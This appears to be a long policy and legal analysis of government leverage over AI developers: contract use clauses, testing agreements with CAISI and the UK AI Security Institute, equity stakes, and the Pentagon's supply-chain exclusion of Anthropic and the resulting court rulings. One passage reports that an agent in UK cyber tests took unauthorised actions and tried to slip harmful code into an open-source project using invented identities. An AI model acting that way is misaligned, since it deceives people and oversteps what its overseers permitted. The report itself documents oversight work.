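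OpenAI's March wording ties its ban on surveilling Americans to existing law. It mentions commercially acquired data, so the office could not easily argue that the ban excludes bought records, as it might have under February's reference to "private information". But the Pentagon's lawyers could say that the project's purpose is base security and that any surveillance of Americans is incidental, not intentional. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" may leave the ban with little effect unless the contract defines surveillance to include foreseeable side effects. The lawyers would decide whether the ban applied before the project began. OpenAI could dispute their view, but a ruling might take months or years.

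With a plain any-lawful-use clause, the vendor cannot object under the contract once the government's lawyers have approved the project, unless it can show that they were wrong about the law. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes bind the government whatever the contract says. The people tracked might be able to sue, but they would first have to learn that the government had tracked them.

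| Wording | Who decides before the project starts | Who can decide later | What the vendor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ban | The office, subject to the vendor's objection | A court or agreed dispute process | Refuse support, claim breach or terminate, even if the use is legal |
| Ban tied to existing law | The Pentagon's lawyers | A court or agreed dispute process | Claim breach or terminate if the use falls within the legal limits written into the contract |
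| Any lawful use | The Pentagon's lawyers | A court, if someone can bring a case | Object, decline to renew, or claim breach if the use is illegal |

Control of the software can matter more than how these terms are worded. If OpenAI runs its own classifiers, they might block the project even when the contract seems to allow it. Google, by contrast, would have to adjust a filter at the government's request. A vendor whose model runs inside another company's platform may not know how the model is being used. According to The Intercept, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in a particular airstrike in the Iran war.

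Termination is a crude remedy because it withdraws the model from every use, including those the vendor approves of, and comes only after the disputed use. The vendor may also be unable to terminate. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement.

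### What competition between vendors gives a small buyer

A small buyer can get a term that most vendors dislike if at least a few good vendors will accept it. Suppose three firms offer equally good models, and an any-lawful-use clause would cost them $5 million, $20 million and $60 million in lost staff and customers. A government that could buy only from the most reluctant firm would have to pay at least $60 million extra. If all three compete, the most willing firm can win by asking for just under the $20 million extra that its nearest rival would need. If a fourth firm had no objection to the clause, the extra cost would fall to just under $5 million.

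This calculation depends on the quality of the models but not on the buyer's share of any firm's revenue. With the original three firms, the most reluctant firm's model would have to be worth over $40 million more to the government than the others' to justify paying an extra $60 million instead of just under $20 million.

Altman described this pressure to OpenAI's staff, predicting that at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want" (quoted in Tillipman). He hoped OpenAI's better models would persuade officials to put up with its safety systems.

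The drawback is that the most willing vendor sets the baseline for everyone else. Google's agreement, two months after OpenAI's, gave the government more say over safety filters. But two deals are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI's terms became stricter between February and March. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott had helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. A firm that gets most of its money and staff from outside government also has to worry about how employees and users will react.

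Competition can also make vendors less willing to warn the government about bad terms. Tillipman argues in Washington Technology that if bargaining hard can get companies excluded, they will accept whatever officials demand, even terms that serve neither side.

An agency could use the same competition to obtain better security or more testing. The Pentagon chose instead to have firms compete on speed and objectivity. Hegseth's memorandum made delivering the latest models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for future purchases, and called for objectivity benchmarks to serve as another.

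### A supplier's veto and the limits of contracts

The government's case for any-lawful-use terms is that elected leaders and military commanders, who answer to the public and the law, should decide how the armed forces fight. Toh and Mullins report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks with Anthropic, argued that "the rules and the policies of the United States military" should not be in one company's hands. A vendor could change its policy after the armed forces had come to rely on its model, or disable the model during an operation. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility.

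This argument is strongest against a vendor that can cut off a service without warning. The government could deal with that danger by requiring the vendor to keep the model running for a fixed period after any dispute begins. The argument is weaker against a restriction that both sides agree on in advance, because commanders can plan around it and buy another model for the excluded work. Tillipman points out that contractors often restrict how the government uses their products.

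Tillipman objects to using contracts to settle questions about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and wants Congress and the courts to answer them instead. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, so the limits on surveillance can differ from one vendor to the next. The public has no formal part in negotiating them and often cannot read them. OpenAI's chief executive announced important contract changes on social media after a weekend of criticism. The government interprets the legal limits when it acts, and a vendor's remedies usually come too late to prevent a use it objects to.

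Congress may not act on military AI. In April, Axios described congressional work on it as stalled. Until Congress legislates, a contract can add something to existing law. Tillipman accepts that even a clause restating the law may be useful, because it can let the vendor treat an illegal use as a breach of contract. OpenAI also improved its surveillance wording within days, far faster than Congress could have passed a statute. Officials therefore have good reason to negotiate careful terms, but another administration or another vendor can replace those terms just as quickly.

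### Whether government terms spread to other customers

Supporters of using procurement to shape AI hope that a vendor will adopt a government requirement for all its customers, since maintaining one product is cheaper than maintaining two. The GSA clause is a useful test of this because GSA negotiates for many agencies and its terms cover ordinary office software.

So far the influence has mostly run from vendors to the government. After vendors objected, GSA limited the June licence to features they already sold commercially and replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American-controlled models. The final version applies only when the government is buying AI, and generally excludes tools that contractors use internally. A GSA spokesperson told Will that the changes were meant in part to improve "commercial workability". The Pentagon's demands may not spread either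 if vendors meet them with separate national security versions, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov and the "Mission Models" in OpenAI's contract papers.

Slight evidence suggests that government terms influence private contracts. The March draft required a vendor to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one, and to let them run their own tests. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) urges private buyers to copy the same combination from the September clause. This is one commentator's advice, and it does not show that companies have followed it. But private customers have their own reasons to want such a term, since any business can suffer when a vendor changes its model, whereas few of them need a licence that covers every lawful government purpose.

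### What the clauses do for risk oversight

An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose but gives it no oversight of the model's risks. OpenAI's safety systems provide a kind of oversight, but it consists of the company monitoring the government's use of the model.

GSA's final clause goes further by letting agencies run automated assessments of a model for safety, among other things, and suspend its use at any time, Will reports. Vendors must report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safeguards. An agency could therefore stop using a dangerous model immediately, but the vendor could keep selling it to everyone else. The June draft exempted vendors from disclosing model weights, source code and trade secrets. Automated assessments like these reveal much more about how a model behaves than about how its developer trained it or protects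 it from theft.

The Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements came closer to giving early warning. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to brief officials on the performance of frontier models and to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The stated purpose was to help the department understand the risks of future models and "avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products, and said their forecasts so far had little evidence behind them. A briefing also gives officials no right to check what they hear, but it may help an agency with its own experts decide which tests to ask for.

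Hegseth's January memorandum works against such oversight. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles to rapid use, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. A March letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026) criticised the strategy for neglecting governance and legal oversight.

A minor customer could ask for more than these contracts provide, such as access to new models before release, prompt notice if someone steals the weights, and permission for government specialists to run their own tests. Some developers have already given officials early access voluntarily, so they may be willing to promise it in writing. But these rights normally end with the contract, so an agency that drops a vendor in a dispute over use rights would also lose its right to learn about that vendor's next models.

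## Offering firms things that only a government can give

An AI developer that can do without the Pentagon's money may still want things that no private customer can offer. A government can give the developer's staff security clearances, warn it about foreign hackers, test its models against classified knowledge of weapons, or lease it federal land. Officials can offer these in return for access they could not get as buyers.

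In the earlier bargaining example, the government, as a minor customer, got 30 out of a deal worth 100 because its fallback was 20 and the firm's was 60. Suppose the government adds a benefit that is worth 40 to the firm and costs 10 to provide. The deal is now worth 130, and the government gets 45. The government gains only if the firm must sign the deal to receive the benefit. If officials provide it before the firm signs, the firm's fallback rises to 100 and the government's falls to 10. The government then gets 20, less than the 30 it would have got by offering nothing.

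| What a firm may want | What the government could ask in return | What it has asked |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance and cleared staff | Secure premises, disclosure of owners, protection of model weights | Vetting and security rules |
| Threat information and protection from theft | Stronger defences, prompt notice of a theft | Voluntary cooperation on software flaws |
| Expert testing for weapons risks | Early access, versions without safeguards | Both, by voluntary agreement |
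| Land and power for data centres | Testing and security for models developed there | Testing, in an order since revoked |
| Government data and computing | Shared results, vetting of users | Vetting and security rules |
| Export permission | Stronger safeguards, early access | Anthropic offered both in 2026 |
| Public investment | Votes, information, inspection | Shares in Intel, without information rights |

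### Clearances and cloud authorisation

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon office that vets contractors, granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after the 18 months already described. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration also authorised Claude under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the approvals (FedRAMP High and the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5) were the highest available for unclassified information.

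These approvals are valuable because a competitor cannot buy them quickly. They also let officials examine the firm, as clearances did in Cold War contracting. But a facility clearance is meant to protect the government's secrets, which don't include the weights of a commercial model, so an official who wants the developer to guard its weights against foreign spies has to ask for that separately.

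The Pentagon granted the clearance, which Anthropic had waited a year and a half for, while the company's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare were in force. When it later demanded that the company drop those limits, it could no longer offer the clearance in return. The clearance also weakened the government's case in court. The district judge cited it, among other facts, in finding that the department had not regarded the limits as a security risk before the dispute. An appeals panel later upheld the supply chain risk designation. Still, a clearance is a finding about security, so officials will struggle to justify withdrawing one because they dislike a company's contract terms.

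Threat information has been a weaker bargaining tool. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could cooperate voluntarily on finding and fixing software flaws. Officials could have made membership depend on prompt reports of stolen weights, but the order sets no such condition. The president's new AI task force offered nothing in return when it said in October that developers must report security incidents, a statement reported in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

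### Testing agreements in the United States

Developers have a practical reason to let the government test their models. A company can't easily check whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because it isn't supposed to have those secrets. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, can bring in people who know them.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, NIST. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can see what a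 model can do before any filter blocks it. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. Agencies got nothing comparable from the contract clauses they negotiated as customers.

NIST's announcement describes no power to delay a release, and the president's June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not create one. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and the government helps to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence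 without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

The order's inducements are subtle. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, points out that the choice of trusted partners makes taking part a competitive asset. It adds that because the test is secret, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by engaging with the government.

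Officials soon obtained a delay anyway. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because the Commerce Department had put export restrictions on Anthropic's models two weeks before OpenAI complied. The think tank regularly criticizes the administration, but the timing supports its point. OpenAI may have valued the government's goodwill or feared the same treatment, so its 12-day wait is poor evidence that inducements work without a threat.

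Outsiders also can't tell what each side has promised. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that the large developers have read it, but that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and rules on who meets it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as the Lincoln Laboratory, which designed SAGE, also assess the models. These centres take no money from developers and already have staff with security clearances.

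### How much Britain could see

Britain is a test of whether a government can learn a lot about AI models without being a major customer. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, cannot legally make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). It therefore cannot delay a release. The institute evaluated more than 30 advanced models in its first two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). That total includes some open-source models, so it doesn't show how often companies gave the institute something the public lacked. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google DeepMind. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined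 to give "a running commentary", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes Anthropic's account of the access it gave government researchers up to September 2025. The researchers received systems at several stages of development, configurations that the public never saw and internal security information, and they tried to get round early versions of the safeguards. Anthropic used their findings to improve its defences, which helps explain why it gave them this access.

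The institute also made findings that were embarrassing to the company. In the summer of 2026 it ran 122 cyber tests with internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, Ticong reports. In one case an agent tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project, using made-up identities to win over its maintainer. A human rejected the code. The institute acknowledged that the setup did not resemble commercial use, and the government had no right to inspect anything, but Anthropic responded by pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening its containment.

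Weeks later, on September 1, Anthropic launched its next model, Mythos 5.1, for approved American organisations without first submitting it to the institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation, "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, but the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier. Either American agencies had already finished testing that model or the policy was newer than the official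 suggested.

The White House dropped its request after 17 days. By then selected American organisations had been using Mythos 5.1 for almost six weeks, and no later test could replace one done before launch, when Anthropic could still change the safeguards. Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the reversal. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as "very confident" of testing the latest models, but also as warning that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

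So a small buyer can see a great deal if the firm's home government allows it. The skills Britain could offer the companies were enough until Washington objected, and then it needed diplomacy with the United States. A British statute could require testing before a model is sold in Britain, though a developer could respond by launching elsewhere first. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan did not rule out such a statute in August.

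### Land, power and government data

Data centres need land, permits and large amounts of electricity, and the US government controls sites that have all three. In January 2025 President Biden made the clearest attempt so far to trade a physical resource for oversight of AI risks. He ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to offer some of their land for large AI data centres. Companies would pay the full cost of building and running them, and would have to cooperate in evaluating the national security risks of models developed there.

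President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before it had been in force long enough to judge. Its replacement, meant to speed up permits, did not repeat the testing condition. The Energy Department then named four sites for data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

Even under Biden's terms, the leverage would have been limited. Companies can build on private land, so federal land is worth only the time and money it saves them. A lease also lasts much longer than a generation of models. Once a company has spent billions of dollars on a site, evicting it over a missed test would probably also shut down computing that other people rely on. Conditions on land therefore need smaller penalties that officials would be willing to impose, such as a higher rent.

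A government can more easily withhold data and computing. In November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to combine federal scientific data and the national laboratories' supercomputers with advanced AI. The order calls for vetting and security rules for outside users. An agency that controls a dataset could add a condition each time it renews access, though a developer would keep any model it had already trained on the data.

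Export permission is another thing that firms want and only a government can give. To end the June restrictions on its models, Anthropic tightened their safeguards and offered the US government more early access, IT Pro reports. This is closer to a threat than an inducement, because officials had first taken the permission away.

### Buying a share of the company

A shareholder can usually vote, and a large one can expect management to listen. The US government gave up most of that influence when it took a stake in Intel in August 2025. According to Intel's announcement, the government bought 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion at $20.47 a share. The money had already been committed to Intel, with $5.7 billion coming from grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion from the programme that pays Intel to make secure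 chips for the Pentagon.

The government got no board seat and no special rights to information. It agreed to vote with Intel's directors on matters that need shareholders' approval, with limited exceptions. It also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its contract chipmaking business falls below 51 percent. The warrant gives Intel's management a reason not to sell the factories, because a sale could dilute the other shareholders.

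The grants had given the government more say in some respects than the shares it took in exchange, which officials had promised to vote as the board wished. Under the grants, Intel had to meet project milestones to receive the money, and the government could reclaim some of it or share in profits. The new deal removed the milestones and ended the claw-back and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. Some restrictions survived, including limits on share buybacks.

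Governments could have asked AI developers for more. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a single "golden share", which carries no claim on profits but lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could give the government a right to inspect the developer's security or see its test results, and would cost the public nothing.

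In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposal for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund, with Anthropic staying out. The next month the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested that leading AI companies each give a 5 percent stake to US sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). None of these reports describes a completed transfer. A firm that volunteers shares presumably expects something in return, perhaps friendlier treatment from the government.

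A government that owns shares in a company has a financial reason to regulate it less strictly. The government loses $433 million on paper for every dollar that Intel's share price falls. A 5 percent stake in an AI developer worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, and a safety order that cut the developer's value by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and also runs CAISI, which tests AI models. If the department held shares in OpenAI too, it would profit from the sale of models it was testing.

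A government can have this conflict without owning anything. CAISI is both the industry's tester and its main point of contact in Washington, and the president's order treats American dominance in AI as a goal. But wanting the industry to succeed has not stopped the administration from acting against individual firms. It restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold one back.

### When a firm keeps its side of the bargain

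The testing agreements have held up better than might be expected of voluntary agreements, which companies can walk away from. CAISI's first two agreements survived a change of president, and three more large developers joined. OpenAI kept submitting models to the British in the same weeks that Anthropic did not. Nobody has confirmed why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1, but it told customers that it was coordinating with the US government on wider access, which suggests that pressure from Washington mattered more than any wish to avoid scrutiny.

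Repetition helps explain why these agreements last. Suppose each round of testing is worth 3 to a developer, and withholding one model would gain it 10 by avoiding a delay. If each round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, the future rounds are worth 27 in total, and the developer should cooperate. If the chance is only 50 percent, they are worth 3, and it should withhold the model.

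The calculation assumes that one refusal would end the cooperation for good. Britain could not credibly threaten that, because it wanted the access back. A testing body has more leverage when a developer would miss its findings, which is a reason to pay for scarce expertise in nuclear and biological weapons. Each new model also needs a new test, whereas a clearance, a lease or a block of public money goes to the firm once. An official who wants lasting access in return for one of these should therefore grant it in stages, with each stage depending on the last.

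## Shutting a firm out of government supply chains

A government that buys little from a firm may still buy a great deal from the firm's customers. If it orders those customers to keep the firm's products out of government work, the firm can lose much of their business. The Pentagon tried this on Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to license Claude for two military uses. Anthropic still refused. By the end of September, one federal court had struck down most of the government's measures and another had upheld the exclusion that mattered most to the Pentagon.

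### Why customers go further than they have to

An exclusion order under US law affects only government work, but many contractors are more cautious than it requires because they could lose their government business. Suppose a contractor makes $50 million a year in profit from the Pentagon, and giving up Claude entirely would cost it $1 million a year. If it sees more than a 2 percent chance that keeping Claude would cost it the Pentagon's business, dropping Claude is cheaper.

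Officials can therefore put more pressure on a firm with a vague order than with a precise one. If everyone knows that an order covers only defence systems, a contractor risks almost nothing by using the firm's product elsewhere. But a contractor may comply with an order whose limits are unclear, even if its lawyers consider the order illegal. As the US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out, the Pentagon has broad authority to choose its contractors, so it could punish a disobedient one by quietly hiring someone else next time.

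### Two laws for excluding a supplier

The Pentagon relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left defence networks open to attack through their components. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can also use it. The district court set out the terms of section 3252, and the D.C. Circuit set out those of section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

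| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect the Pentagon's national security systems from sabotage through suppliers | Keep agencies from using information technology that endangers national security |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | "Any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
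| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the kinds of procurement action the agency may take |
| Other steps | Consult procurement officials, and tell Congress which milder measures the Pentagon considered | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, though an agency can delay this in urgent cases |
| Reach | Suppliers and subcontractors for national security systems | Contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
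| Court of review | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Both laws define the risk partly by its effects, such as denying or disrupting use of the product. Neither gives the Pentagon power over a contractor's unrelated business.

Officials had little experience using either law this way, so contractors had few earlier cases to help them interpret the measures. The law blog Notice & Comment described section 4713 as "rarely used", and Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called the section 3252 designation unprecedented.

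### From the negotiations to the ban

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. According to the district court, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could select and attack a target without human involvement.

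Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it wanted one without these limits.

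In January and February both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He then threatened to exclude the company or compel it to comply unless it accepted all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on February 27. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

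At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said the military's contractors, suppliers and partners could no longer conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, though Anthropic would have to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

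Michael then completed a four-page memorandum on the risk on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Anthropic received notice on March 4. On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Civilian agencies had already begun to act on the president's post. An instruction at the State Department was to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

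On March 9 Anthropic sued in California over the president's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation. It challenged the section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that could hear that claim. The California court blocked the measures challenged there on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude during the litigation.

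### The ban on all business and the narrower exclusion

The government took four measures against Anthropic, and they differed greatly in reach.

| Measure | What it prohibited | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post of February 27 | Any federal agency's use of Anthropic's technology | The California court ruled that agencies had acted unlawfully in carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post of February 27 | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic, even civilian business | The California court ruled it unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute supported it |
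| Section 3252 designation of March 3 | Anthropic's supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | The California court struck it down |
| Section 4713 determination of March 3 | The use of Claude in the Pentagon's information systems by the department or its contractors | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic put the most pressure on the company and had the least legal support. The government's lawyers asked the district court to assume that he could not have meant what he wrote, because he plainly lacked the authority. But Hegseth had not withdrawn the order, and at a hearing in March the lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it.

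The Justice Department also told the court that the designation was narrow. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department said contractors could use Claude for commercial work and for other agencies. It said they could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. But these assurances concerned section 3252, and the exclusion now in force rests on section 4713, so a contractor cannot safely assume that the same exceptions apply.

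The dispute affected companies that had no part in it. Trade associations told the California court that the measures had led to cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships. Several law firms warned contractors that the order might apply very broadly and suggested they reconsider their relationship with the company.

Some lawyers remained cautious after the ban on all business failed in court. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the D.C. Circuit's decision, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that did so would voluntarily do much of what Hegseth had no power to order.

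### The California ruling

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor. But the government had gone much further than changing vendors, and she concluded that it wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticised it.

**Retaliation.** The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for speaking on public issues. Lin found evidence of a retaliatory motive in the measures. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had increased as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public, although Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years.

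The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had kept quiet. It argued that the company's refusal to sign was reason enough. But its lawyers had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed. Lin treated this as a concession that the company could not have avoided the measures by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

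**Due process.** Anthropic had no chance to answer the allegations before the government acted. Lin found that it could easily have corrected a basic mistake, Michael's warning that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic cannot reach, alter or switch off a model it has delivered to the Pentagon's systems. The government dropped this claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. Lin answered that this concern was not urgent, because the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

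Section 3252 covers what an "adversary" might do to sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, and not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to tell Congress which milder measures the department had considered. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Officials could correct these procedural errors in another case, but the statute, as Lin read it, would still not cover an open disagreement.

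Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled against the company on claims involving agencies that had taken no part or had taken only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the statute's wider definition, which covers "any person", not only an adversary, who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

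On this reading, a supplier can meet the definition without hostile intent. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it controls the product in a way that denies users some functions. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but that the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's concern. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about this, and that press accounts linked the exchange to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro,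 on January 3.

Lin had given such incidents much less weight. She noted that when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei had also told it that the company did not object to Claude's use in the military operation.

Anthropic argued that it could not interfere with an installed model. The majority replied that the Pentagon will need new versions, each shaped by the company's training, and cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". The majority also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over milder measures, because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have taken time and money and left some uncertainty. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, considered the company's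 response and rejected it on June 3. The judges therefore held that any failure to give earlier notice had done no harm.

They rejected the free speech claim because, in their view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. She read the definition's use of "manipulate" in light of the words before it, which include sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, and concluded that it covers only intentional subversion by deceptive means. In her view, the law's legislative history supported this reading because it showed that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and enforced them honestly.

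Henderson also warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being excluded too. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The wording gives each side some support. Congress left the word "adversary" out of the 2018 law, which supports the majority's reading. But if any control that denies a function is enough, it is hard to see why Congress mentioned sabotage and malice. The majority's reading also covers much ordinary AI development. OpenAI's safety classifiers, for example, can block a request that its Pentagon contract allows, so they could count as manipulation that denies a function. A vendor's main protection would then be the requirement that an agency head find exclusion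 necessary.

#### What the two rulings leave open

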